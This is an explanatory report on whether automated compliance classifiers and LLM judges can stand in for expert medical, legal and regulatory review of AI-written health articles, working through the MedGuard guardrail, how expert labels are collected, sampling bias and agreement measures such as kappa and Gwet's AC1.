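# Whether a compliance classifier can stand in for expert review of AI-generated health content

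## What a compliance classifier does and what an expert reviewer does

Hospitals, insurers, drug companies and health publishers increasingly write patient material with large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Someone has to check this material before patients read it, and that is slow. *Artificial Authority*, a Mayo Clinic review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which a model graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. At ten minutes each, 10,000 health articles would take one physician nearly 1,700 hours.

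A compliance classifier is a model that reads a health text and returns pass or fail, or a score, against stated medical, legal or policy requirements. Expert review is an assessment by qualified clinicians, or by regulatory or legal reviewers, against the requirements that apply to the text. An organisation that publishes a text based only on a pass is treating that pass as equal to expert review. Expert review consists of several jobs, which differ in what reviewers look for and which sources they consult.

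### Clinical review

A clinician checks whether a health text is accurate and what could happen to a patient who follows it. In a study that Genovese and colleagues summarise, three experts rated each of 1,080 AI-written answers to patients' questions on eight points. Some concerned the text itself: agreement with scientific consensus, inappropriate or incorrect content, bias, empathy and grammar. Others required the expert to imagine a patient acting on the answer: how much harm could follow, how likely that harm was, and what important content was missing. Missing content is hard to check because there is no sentence to point to. An article on ibuprofen that never mentions stomach bleeding may contain nothing false, and only a reader who already expects the warning will notice that it is missing.

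Clinicians also check statements against records. To test a fact-checking system called VeriFact, three clinicians compared 13,290 statements from hospital summaries with the patients' own files. According to Genovese and colleagues, this took 1,618 hours of clinician time, or roughly seven minutes per statement. A general health article has no patient file to check against, so its reviewer uses treatment guidelines, drug references, and experience of the people likely to read it. In both kinds of review, conscientious clinicians can disagree.

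Little is known about whether automated judges can use a patient's circumstances in the same way. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies of models that grade health text and found none that assessed whether the judge considered patient context.

### Medical, legal and regulatory review

A committee reviews text that promotes a medicine or device. DIA Global Forum's *Best Practices in the US* describes the usual arrangement, known as MLR, in which representatives of the medical, legal and regulatory departments review the text together, chiefly under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Their questions overlap, but each reviewer checks the text against a different document.

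The medical reviewer, who typically has a medical, pharmacy or doctoral degree, evaluates whether the content is scientifically valid and consistent with the labeling approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the law firm Manatt's *Promotional Review Best Practices*, the legal reviewer confirms compliance with federal, state and local law and with company policy, and watches for false claims and violations of the Anti-Kickback Statute, which restricts payments that induce business under federal health programs. In RAPS's *Regulatory and Legal Roles in Promotional Review Committee Meetings* (2020), the regulatory reviewer decides whether a branded piece needs prescribing information or more "fair balance", meaning adequate presentation of risks alongside benefits.

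A single sentence can therefore need two separate checks. In Manatt's account of claim substantiation, the medical reviewer checks the claim against the reference materials, while the legal and regulatory reviewers check that the label supports it. This covers implied claims as well as express ones. A claim based on a good trial can still fail because the approved label does not support it. The FDA's promotion office divides the work similarly. According to RAPS's *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products*, the office is most likely to ask for a medical consultation when it cannot trace a claim directly to the prescribing information.

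PMCPA's *Clause 8*, from the 2021 edition of the British drug industry's advertising code, requires a registered doctor or pharmacist (or a dentist, for dental products) to certify the final form of promotional material by signature, and bars the person who drew up the material from certifying it. PMCPA, which administers the code, added in guidance last revised in June 2025 that companies cannot meet such a requirement solely by using AI. However accurate a classifier is, it can replace at most the reviewer's judgment on material under this code, not the accountable signature.

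### Kinds of automated scorer

The simplest design is a fine-tuned classifier, a pretrained model that developers train further on labeled texts until its outputs match the labels. The rules are implicit in those examples, so a rule change generally requires new labels and more training.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade text, including text that another model wrote. In the prompted version, the criteria are in the instructions, where anyone can edit them. In G-EVAL, one of the designs that Genovese and colleagues review, the model first writes out steps for applying each criterion, then fills in a form with a rating. The system weights the possible ratings by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5, the score is 4.4. Prometheus 2, a trained judge, merges a model trained to score single answers with one trained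 to choose between two. Most judges in health research, though, are general-purpose products. Li and colleagues found that the judges had no medical specialisation in 43 of 49 studies.

A guardrail is a scorer that developers place between a generator and its readers so that it can block a text before it reaches them. The term refers to the scorer's position in the system, so either of the other designs can serve as a guardrail.

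Scorers also differ in what they return:

- **A score per criterion.** The model grades one text against a rubric, say 1 to 5 for accuracy. Somebody must then decide which scores count as a pass.
- **A comparison of two texts.** The model picks the better one. This helps with qualities that are hard to grade in isolation, but the better of two articles may still break a rule. Comparing every pair among 10,000 articles would also take about 50 million judgments.
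- **Pass or fail.** The model makes the decision itself, and any doubt disappears from the output unless a reason or a probability comes with it.

Li and colleagues put the first and third formats together as "pointwise" scoring, which 42 of their 49 studies used. Seven used comparisons.

How an organisation uses the output matters at least as much. It may average the scores over many texts into an evaluation score, to compare two generators or follow one over time. It may use the scorer as a release gate and release only the texts that pass. Or it may use the result as a signal to train the generator, but that signal won't correct anything the scorer overlooks. Of the 49 studies, 37 concerned evaluation and benchmarking, three concerned training, and nine used the judge as part of a system of several cooperating models. Only one study had reached production deployment.

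An automated scorer takes the expert reviewer's place when it is used as a gate, deciding which articles are released. Most published work is about using scorers to evaluate generators, and that evidence does not carry over easily to gating. A scorer that makes random errors can rank two generators correctly over thousands of articles and still let through an article containing a dangerous dose. In a weaker form of gate, the scorer only sets the order in which experts review the articles. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) takes this approach to insurers' published pages, with a model setting priorities and people making the decisions.

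### Counting the errors

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 AI-written health articles, and experts would find that 400 of them break at least one requirement if they reviewed them all. The experts' verdict on each article is its reference label, and the articles they judge to break a requirement are violations. The organisation runs a classifier that flags 90% of violations and passes 95% of compliant articles.

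| | Violation | Compliant | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Classifier flags** | 360 caught | 480 flagged in error | 840 |
| **Classifier passes** | 40 missed | 9,120 passed correctly | 9,160 |
| **Total** | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of violations that the classifier flags: 360 of 400, or 90%. Specificity is the share of compliant articles that it passes: 9,120 of 9,600, or 95%. Prevalence is the share of all articles that are violations, here 4%. It is a property of the articles rather than the classifier, but much of the table depends on it. The 480 false alarms outnumber the 360 correct flags because 5% of 9,600 compliant articles is more than 90% of 400 violations.

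A pass lowers the chance that an article is a violation from 4% to about 0.4% (40 in 9,160). Whether publishing those 40 violations is tolerable depends on how serious they are, but a missing disclaimer and a tenfold overdose each count as one violation in the table.

Developers often report one number, F1, in place of sensitivity and specificity. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are violations (360 of 840, or 43%), by taking their harmonic mean:

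$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

For the running example this gives an F1 of 58%. On a test set of 10,000 texts in which half are violations, the same classifier, still catching 90% of violations and clearing 95% of compliant texts, catches 4,500 violations, misses 500 and raises 250 false alarms. Its precision rises to 95% and its F1 to 92%. An F1 score therefore means little to a prospective user who does not know the prevalence in the test set, and many test sets are half violations by design.

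### A worked case: LingSante MedGuard

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (Li, Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent guardrail for medical AI. The guardrail takes three inputs: a candidate response $r$, the available context $c$ (the user's question, patient information, images, evidence) and a scope $s$, which names the risk domain and the criteria to apply. It outputs a label, Safe or Unsafe, with a written reason. The correct label is Safe only if $c$ supports the conclusion that $r$ is safe under $s$. Otherwise the correct label is Unsafe, including when missing or conflicting information leaves a material safety concern unresolved.

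That last rule puts the burden of proof on the text, much as promotional review puts it on the company making a claim. It also combines two findings that a human reviewer would report separately, "this breaks a rule" and "I can't tell". "I can't tell" could become common for general health articles, because they don't include any particular patient's details. The developers' tests don't show how common, because they were run on responses to specific cases.

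The scope covers one of three domains. Safety concerns harm to a patient who acts on the response, compliance concerns laws, professional requirements, institutional procedures and platform policies, and ethics concerns matters such as consent, confidentiality and discrimination. One of the developers' compliance examples is advice to delay a legally required report of an infectious disease until the patient consents. This advice sounds scrupulous, and a reader has to know the reporting rule to see the fault. In a safety example, a response recommends a statin for a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dL and cites a guideline that excludes levels above 190. The treatment may well be right, but the response is Unsafe because the guideline it cites does not apply to this patient. This is close to what a medical reviewer looks for when checking a claim's references.

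MedGuard comes in three sizes, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and was trained by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The developers first built seven teacher models, one for the Safe/Unsafe decision and six for narrower skills such as applying rules, checking calculations and retrieving evidence. They then trained a student model, the only one that runs when MedGuard is used, on answers the teachers had written. In a second stage, the student wrote its own answers, and the teacher for each task scored them token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). This training made the student more likely to produce tokens to which the teacher had assigned a higher probability than the student had.

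When the rule specialist's developers gave the untrained base models explicit rules to apply, average performance fell by 0.4 points at the smallest size and 1.3 at the middle one, and rose only at the largest, by 1.2. After training in the use of rules, models of all three sizes performed better with them. For prompted judges generally, then, putting the regulation in the prompt may not be enough.

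On the developers' own benchmark, MedGuardBench, the three model sizes reach mean F1 scores of 82.3%, 82.4% and 87.4%. The mean gives equal weight to 11 subsets, and scores vary widely between them. The largest model scores 97.9% on one set of safety questions but 59.1% on drug interactions and 63.1% on contraindications, which a pharmacist would look up in a drug reference. Those two medication tasks make up a third of the benchmark's records but count for only two elevenths of the mean.

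The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* labels several base-model scores as plain F1 in its main results but labels the same scores "Macro F1" elsewhere. Macro F1 is the average of one F1 for the Unsafe class and another for the Safe class. If the main results use that average throughout, a coin toss would score about 50% on this benchmark, and the medication scores look even weaker. Readers also can't calculate the number of missed violations from the headline figure. On a separate test of medical calculations, the general model GLM-5.2 scored an F1 of 71.2% by flagging nearly everything. It caught 98.8% of the risky cases and, by arithmetic from the published figures, passed only about a fifth of the sound ones.

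The developers adapted five existing datasets into 7,294 pairs, each with one Safe and one Unsafe response to the same case. For the most part, nobody reviewed a text to decide its label. Some labels came from the source datasets' annotations. Where no natural pair existed, the developers constructed one so that one response met the requirements and the other violated a chosen requirement, and they used models to help check the result. Licensed physicians later reviewed a random sample of 500 examples per domain and found 98.6% of the labels correct for safety, 96.0% for compliance and 99.2% for ethics.

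Those are good figures, and they make it unlikely that bad labels explain much of the score. But the physicians were checking existing answers. For the constructed pairs, the score measures how well MedGuard finds a planted violation, not how well it agrees with an expert who reads an ordinary article without knowing whether anything is wrong with it. Planted errors can also leave traces. The developers audited 1,339 faulty texts from other annotated collections, which they were using to train the specialist that locates errors, and found that 82.3% of the errors were in the final third of the text. They therefore varied the positions of errors in their own training data.

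The compliance score needs the most careful interpretation. Physicians checked the benchmark's compliance labels, and the developers mention no legal or regulatory reviewers. The compliance items cover clinical practice and the handling of research and data, so the 87.4% average is no evidence about fair balance or consistency with a product's approved label. The developers state that MedGuard does not replace qualified clinical judgment, and they leave each application to decide whether to accept a response, request a revision or refer it to a person.

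Other groups have started with expert review. For *MedVAL-Bench*, 12 physicians assessed 840 AI-generated medical texts for clinically significant errors. Sword Health, a digital care company, had three licensed psychologists label conversations turn by turn for signs of risk, and they marked 3.7% of the turns as unsafe. That rate is close to the 4% in the running example and far below the 50% built into MedGuardBench.

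## Setting the criteria and collecting expert labels

A classifier's sensitivity and specificity depend on the reference labels, so the same classifier would score differently if other experts had labelled the same articles differently. Before anyone looks at the classifier's output, an organisation should therefore decide who the experts are, which articles they read, what they judge and how their verdicts are combined. Otherwise, it's tempting to choose the rules that make the classifier look good.

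### Splitting "compliant" into separate criteria

A verdict of "compliant" combines at least four judgments: the statements are true, the text includes the warnings a reader needs, the right kind of evidence supports each claim, and the text stays within the role of a health article, without diagnosing or prescribing for a reader nobody has examined.

Suppose that 40 of the 400 violations in the running example consist of a missing warning, and that the classifier misses only those 40. Its sensitivity is still 90%, although it can't detect a missing warning at all.

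Separate criteria also show where experts disagree. Take an invented paragraph from an article on migraine:

> Propranolol can help prevent migraines. Most people who take it have far fewer attacks. Don't take it if you have asthma. If you get a migraine every week, start with 40 mg twice a day.

A physician, a pharmacist and a regulatory reviewer read it. All three accept that propranolol is an established preventive, that people with asthma should avoid it, and that the dose is ordinary. They all object to the last sentence, which prescribes a drug to someone whose medical history the writer doesn't know.

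The three reviewers disagree about the rest. The pharmacist wants a warning against stopping the tablets suddenly, which can be dangerous for people with heart disease. The other two expect the prescriber to explain that. The regulatory reviewer wants a source for "most people" and "far fewer", while the physician and the pharmacist think the sentence is a fair summary of the trials.

| Criterion | Physician | Pharmacist | Regulatory reviewer |
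|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Warnings | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Support for claims | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Professional role | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Whole text** | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** |

The reviewers agree perfectly when they judge the text as a whole. A classifier that fails the text because it mistakes 40 mg for an overdose also matches their judgment, so it gets credit for a correct flag.

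Now suppose an editor replaces the last sentence with advice to ask a doctor about preventive treatment. The physician passes the new version, but the pharmacist still fails it on warnings and the regulatory reviewer still fails it on claims. A majority vote on the whole text makes it a violation, two to one. A majority vote on each criterion makes it compliant, because the warnings and the claims each pass two to one. Since the same opinions can produce either result, the organisation has to choose the counting rule in advance. One sensible rule gives each criterion to the reviewer best qualified to judge it and treats any failure as a violation. If the pharmacist decides on warnings and the regulatory reviewer decides on claims, the edited paragraph fails on both criteria.

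More expertise would not resolve these two disputes. The reviewers know the same pharmacology but make different assumptions about what the reader will hear from someone else. A written rule can settle that, for example by requiring any article that names a prescription drug to repeat the most serious warnings on the drug's label. The dispute over "most people" is about which document counts as evidence, so the criterion should name that document and the country whose rules apply. Other disagreements arise because one reviewer misses something, and the usual remedy is a second reviewer.

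Published rubrics are only a partial guide to choosing criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies and sorts their criteria into eight types: behavior, communication, completeness, factuality, presentation, relevance, safety and utility. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) finds six types in 71 studies with human raters: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Neither list has a separate heading for claims that go beyond an approved label, or for texts that overstep a professional role. An organisation that borrows a research rubric will have to write those criteria itself.

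### Rating whole texts or single sentences

Experts can apply a criterion to a whole text (coarse rating) or to one sentence at a time (fine-grained rating). *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Each question had one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians rated the answers in two groups of three, so every answer had three raters. They used both methods in alternating blocks and rated up to six sentences per answer in the fine-grained blocks.

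The physicians rated correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks, each on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". The researchers then merged the five points into three, because distinctions such as "agree" versus "partially agree" had added variation but nothing useful. They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected if raters picked categories at random.

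| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The right-hand column has ranges because the researchers scored the sentence ratings both individually and after combining them into a verdict on the answer.

A physician can usually check whether a sentence is correct by reading it alone. Relevance depends on how the whole answer fits the question, so it is harder to judge when raters see the answer in pieces. Raters agreed poorly on risks with both methods, probably because each rater has to think of the warnings the answer should have contained, and they think of different ones.

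Bologna and colleagues suggest trying risk checklists next. For the migraine paragraph, one item might be "tells readers not to stop suddenly", which a reviewer can check for rather than judge. Experts would still disagree about what belongs on the list, but they would argue about it once per topic instead of once per article.

The agreement score of 0.90 for correctness doesn't establish that physicians agree about which sentences are wrong, and a compliance classifier has to find those sentences. Nearly all the sentences were correct, and Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for that. On a three-point scale, two raters who each called 97% of sentences correct, and picked the other 3% at random, would score about 0.91.

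Whole-text rating may also favor long answers. When the physicians rated whole answers for correctness, GPT-4 and Llama scored 0.92 and 0.93 out of 1, while answers written by other physicians scored only 0.78. Rated sentence by sentence, the physician-written answers scored 0.99, GPT-4 0.98 and Llama 0.93. The physician-written answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for substance. The same mistake could inflate ratings of AI-written health articles.

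Fine-grained rating took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer against 239. Rating only three sentences brought the time back down, and the results correlated strongly (above 0.8) with those from rating six. Sampling like this works well for comparing two generators, but a reference label on whether a particular article is a violation requires someone to read every sentence. If one sentence in an eight-sentence article contains a dangerous dose, a reviewer who reads three at random will miss it five times out of eight.

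### Choosing the experts and combining their verdicts

In the studies that Yang, Ko and Woo reviewed, raters were most often clinicians from a single specialty, and panels usually had five members or fewer. A panel from one specialty is poorly equipped to judge all four criteria in the migraine example. Even physicians may not have the right expertise for the material. Bologna and colleagues recruited physicians on a freelance platform for $25 an hour, and the reported specialties included pathology, radiology and surgery, although the questions came from primary care. The researchers checked credentials as well as they could, but acknowledge that some may have been outdated or exaggerated.

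Individual clinicians can differ widely even on a task with published rules. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short descriptions of imaginary patients. The task was to classify each patient's risk as low-to-moderate, high or very high under European guidelines. Three senior cardiologists first classified every case independently. They disagreed on three cases and settled those by structured discussion, or adjudication. Their final verdicts became the reference standard.

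Eight other clinicians then classified the same cases: three family doctors, three internists and two cardiologists, all with more than three years' experience. The researchers compared each of them with the adjudicated standard using weighted kappa, which discounts chance agreement and penalises an error of two categories more than an error of one. The scores ran from 0.15, little better than chance, to 0.93, close to perfect. Pooling all 240 ratings gave 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.67. All the errors were between neighbouring categories.

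A classifier that matched the adjudicated standard perfectly would score 0.93 against one of these clinicians and 0.15 against another. That spread matters to anyone who plans to use a single clinician's labels as the reference, although it comes from only 30 cases and from sorting patients by risk, which is a different task from reviewing health articles.

Experts may disagree with the label a test case was written to have. The study's researchers expected half of the 30 cases to fall in the low-to-moderate category, but the committee put only five there, so at least ten ended up in a higher category than planned. An organisation that plants violations in test articles should therefore have experts label those articles too, without telling them what it planted.

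Some criteria don't need a vote. The language models in the study were good at extracting the patients' data but poor at working out the risk. When the researchers put the extracted data into the published formula for the 20 cases where it applied, every model's agreement with the committee rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. If a criterion depends only on a calculation or a table, such as a maximum daily dose, software can apply the rule while experts check that it is the right one.

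For the remaining criteria, the organisation has to decide how many experts should read each text. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a single expert assessing the factual content of clinical summaries agreed with a panel of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.67. Adding experts helps because the others can outvote one who makes a mistake. If each expert is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. The real gain is smaller because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

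A majority vote of three experts can also take fewer than three readings per text. Two experts label every text, and a third reads only those on which they disagree. The result is the same as if all three had read everything. If each expert is right 80% of the time, the first two disagree on 32% of texts, so the average is about 2.3 readings per text.

Majority voting works best when experts are as likely to report a false problem as to miss a real one. With many errors in health text, they are more likely to miss the problem. If only one of three experts notices that a dose is ten times too high, the other two will outvote that expert. Adjudication avoids this because the expert who noticed the error can show it to the others. However, it takes more time, and a confident senior colleague can persuade the others without having the better argument. A reasonable compromise is to adjudicate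 every text in which at least one expert reports a serious problem and accept the majority label for the rest.

Experts should write down their verdicts independently, before any discussion and without seeing the classifier's verdict. The organisation should keep these original verdicts because they are the only record of how much the experts disagreed. Experts should also be able to abstain, since a forced guess on a topic outside their field looks just like a considered verdict in the data.

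### One judge, two agreement rates

The way researchers combine expert verdicts can change an LLM judge's score more than changing the judge itself. Li, Li and colleagues cite a case in which the same judge agreed with the experts 83% of the time when their verdicts were combined one way and 51% when they were combined another way. The figures come from *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), in which GPT-4 compared pairs of medical summaries and either chose the better one or declared a tie. Four medical experts did the same for 246 pairs.

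The 83% is the share of pairs on which GPT-4 matched at least one of the four experts, not its agreement with a typical expert. GPT-4's agreement with individual experts ranged from 37% to 51%, and its agreement with their majority verdict was about 51%.

Matching at least one of four experts is easy when they disagree, and these experts often did. All four made the same choice on just 19% of pairs, and at least three did on 54%. A judge picking at random among the three options would match at least one expert with probability 1/3 where all four had chosen the same option, 2/3 where they had chosen two different options between them, and 1 where they had chosen all three. Given the experts' rates of agreement, random picking would match at least one of them on roughly 60% to 76% of pairs, which is not far below the 83%.

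GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict 51% of the time, compared with about a third for random picking, but the majority was often narrow. With four experts, the vote could also split two to two, which counted as a tie even if no expert had called it one. An odd number of experts prevents even splits on a pass/fail question.

Choosing between two summaries depends more on taste than deciding whether a text breaks a rule does, so compliance reviewers should agree more often than these experts did. An agreement rate still means little unless readers know whether it was measured against any one expert, a particular expert, the majority or an adjudicated verdict.

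It also matters whether the labelers are experts. Chen and colleagues asked two people without medical training to judge the simpler summaries together. GPT-4 agreed with them 64% of the time and with the expert majority 51% of the time on the same material. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap may be partly due to chance. If the gap is real, an organisation that has general editors label its test set to save money could make the classifier look closer to clinicians than it is. The two lay raters also reported trouble spotting factual errors in the longer documents, which the researchers left out of the comparison.

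### Choosing which texts to label

Experts will usually label only some of the 10,000 articles. The 840 that the classifier flags are convenient to label because someone has to review them anyway. Labeling all 840 would confirm the 360 violations the classifier caught, but those labels can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because every missed violation is among the 9,160 unlabeled articles that passed. The labels would be the same whether the classifier had missed no violations (100% sensitivity) or 360 (50%).

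Verification bias arises whenever the classifier's output influences which texts experts review and the analysis doesn't account for that influence. Collecting more expert labels doesn't remove the bias if they all come from texts the classifier flagged.

A random sample of all the articles removes the bias but contains few violations. In a separate part of Chen and colleagues' study, four annotators found 13 factual errors in 150 AI-written summaries. Ten of the errors were in the 100 summaries of patients' questions, on which the researchers report a sensitivity of 65% for their automated detector. That figure averages the results for faulty and sound summaries. The published accuracy and precision imply that the detector caught three of the ten errors, or 30%, which is a rough estimate because there were so few errors.

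Missing nothing is also weak evidence when there was little to miss. Let $m$ be the classifier's true miss rate, meaning the share of violations it fails to flag. If the violations in a test are a random sample of all violations, the probability that the classifier catches all $n$ of them is

$$(1-m)^n$$

The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for $m$ gives

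$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a classifier misses none of $n$ violations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$. A classifier that catches all 30 violations in a test could still miss about 10% of violations in general. Lowering the limit to about 1% takes 300 violations without a miss. The violations also need to be distinct, since 30 rewordings of the same overdose test little more than one does.

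At a prevalence of 4%, experts would need to read about 7,500 randomly chosen articles to find 300 violations (300 divided by 0.04). At ten minutes each, that is 1,250 hours of reading for a single set of labels. Labelling each criterion separately would require even more articles. If only 1% of articles lack a required warning, finding 300 of them would take about 30,000 articles, three times as many as the organisation has.

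Stratified sampling reduces the labelling work for experts. The organisation divides the articles into groups, or strata, samples some more heavily than others, and weights each label by the number of articles it represents. Suppose experts label half of the flagged articles and a tenth of the passed ones. If the sample happens to match the true proportions, the result is as follows.

| | Articles | Labeled | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
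|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 840 | 420 | 180 | 2 | 360 |
| **Passed** | 9,160 | 916 | 4 | 10 | 40 |

Without the weights, the classifier appears to catch 180 of 184 violations, a sensitivity of 98%. Weighting corrects the estimate to 360 of 400, or 90%. The experts read 1,336 articles instead of 10,000.

Reweighting removes the bias but leaves considerable uncertainty. The estimate of 40 misses is based on four articles, and a different random sample could easily have contained two or seven. A 95% interval for the number of misses is roughly 11 to 102, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. If the experts had found no violations among the 916 passed articles, the upper limit under the rule of three would be about 0.33% of passed articles, or 30 misses. Sensitivity would then be at least about 92%, assuming the 360 caught violations are counted correctly.

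Labeling more of the flagged articles does little to narrow that range, because the classifier has already caught every violation among them. The organisation needs a way to find likely misses that doesn't depend on the classifier's output. It could create a separate stratum for passed articles that state a dose, discuss pregnancy or have drawn complaints from readers. Suppose 1,000 of the passed articles give doses, and 30 of the 40 misses are among them. Experts who label all 1,000 will find the 30, whereas a one-in-ten sample would find about three. They still have to sample the other 8,160 passed articles, or they won't find any of the violations there.

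## Measuring agreement between the classifier and the experts

Once the experts have labelled a sample, each article in it has a verdict from the experts and one from the classifier. Developers usually reduce these pairs of verdicts to a single number. In the running example, that number could be 0.95, 0.94 or 0.56, depending on the measure they choose.

### Raw agreement

Raw agreement, also called accuracy, is the share of texts on which the two verdicts match:

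$$a = \frac{\text{violations caught} + \text{compliant texts passed}}{\text{all texts}} = \frac{360 + 9{,}120}{10{,}000} = 94.8\%$$

A classifier that passed every article would have 96% raw agreement with the experts. It would miss all 400 violations but avoid the 480 false alarms, and raw agreement counts both kinds of error equally. When violations are rare, the easiest way to improve raw agreement is therefore to flag fewer articles.

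### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own flagging rate but ignored the other's verdicts. If the experts mark a share $p_1$ of texts as violations and the classifier flags a share $p_2$, chance agreement is

$$e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

The experts mark 4% of the articles and the classifier flags 8.4% (840 of 10,000). A classifier that flagged 8.4% of articles at random would agree with the experts on 0.04 × 0.084 + 0.96 × 0.916, or 88.3%, of them. The actual classifier agrees with the experts on 94.8%, so kappa is (94.8 − 88.3) / (100 − 88.3), or about 0.56. This means its agreement is 56% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The classifier that passes everything has a kappa of 0 because it agrees with the experts no more often than expected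 by chance.

Kappa can be well below raw agreement even when violations aren't rare. In their review of 134 studies, Li and colleagues cite a judge with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, close to the 50% expected on a pass/fail question when both labels are equally common.

Kappa is better than raw agreement at revealing when a classifier does no better than chance, but it depends heavily on prevalence. The table shows the same classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, on four sets of texts.

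| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Flagged texts that are violations | Passed texts that are violations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.25 | 15% | 0.11% |
| 4% | 94.8% | 0.56 | 43% | 0.44% |
| 20% | 94.0% | 0.82 | 82% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 95% | 9.5% |

When 4% of the items are violations, the classifier and the experts would agree on 88.3% of items by chance, which leaves 11.7 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement. They disagree on 5.2% of items, or 44% of that gap. When half the items are violations, chance agreement is 50%. The classifier and the experts disagree slightly more often on that set (7.5%), but this is only 15% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

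Many papers describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. A vendor can move a classifier from moderate to almost perfect on this scale by adding violations to the test set.

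The last two columns matter most to someone using the classifier. With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $p$, the share of flagged texts that are violations (the precision) is

$$\frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)}$$

and the share of passed texts that are violations is

$$\frac{(1-Se)\,p}{(1-Se)\,p + Sp\,(1-p)}$$

A team that validates the classifier on a set where half the texts are non-compliant will see 95% of flags confirmed, then find that most flags are false alarms in use, where violations are rarer. Reviewers who learn that more than half of the flags are wrong may dismiss them too quickly. Passes become more reliable as violations become rarer, partly because there are fewer to miss. If only 1% of texts are non-compliant, a vendor could pass every text unchecked and still truthfully advertise that 99% of passed texts are compliant.

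### Gwet's AC1

Some researchers regard kappa's fall at low prevalence as a defect and use Gwet's AC1 instead. It has the same form as kappa but a different correction for chance:

$$AC1 = \frac{a - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}$$

Gwet assumed that raters are certain about some texts and toss a coin for the rest, and that they do this less often when one label dominates. In the running example, $\pi$ is 6.2%, $\gamma$ is 11.6% and AC1 is 0.94.

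The argument for AC1 is that kappa can seem absurdly low. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a 2013 study that Gwet co-wrote, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same two clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 because a few mistakes on a very unbalanced dataset would push kappa close to zero. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used human annotators to validate an analysis of social media comments, kappa was exactly 0 on some subsets because one annotator had given every item the same label, even though the annotators nearly always agreed.

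Vach and Gerke (2023) criticize AC1's formula in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that $\gamma$ is the rate at which two independent raters with the same flagging rate would *disagree*. For a given level of raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one label becomes more dominant, while kappa falls. In one of their examples, two raters each give the rarer label to 10% of items, but never to the same item. They agree on the other 80%, which both give the common label. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76, which many researchers would call "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, although that scale was designed for kappa.

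Vach and Gerke have the better argument when it comes to judging a compliance classifier. The classifier that passes everything has an AC1 of 0.96, higher than the 0.94 of the classifier that catches 360 violations. A kappa of 0 is also fair for a rater who gives every item the same label, since that rater has shown no ability to tell the items apart.

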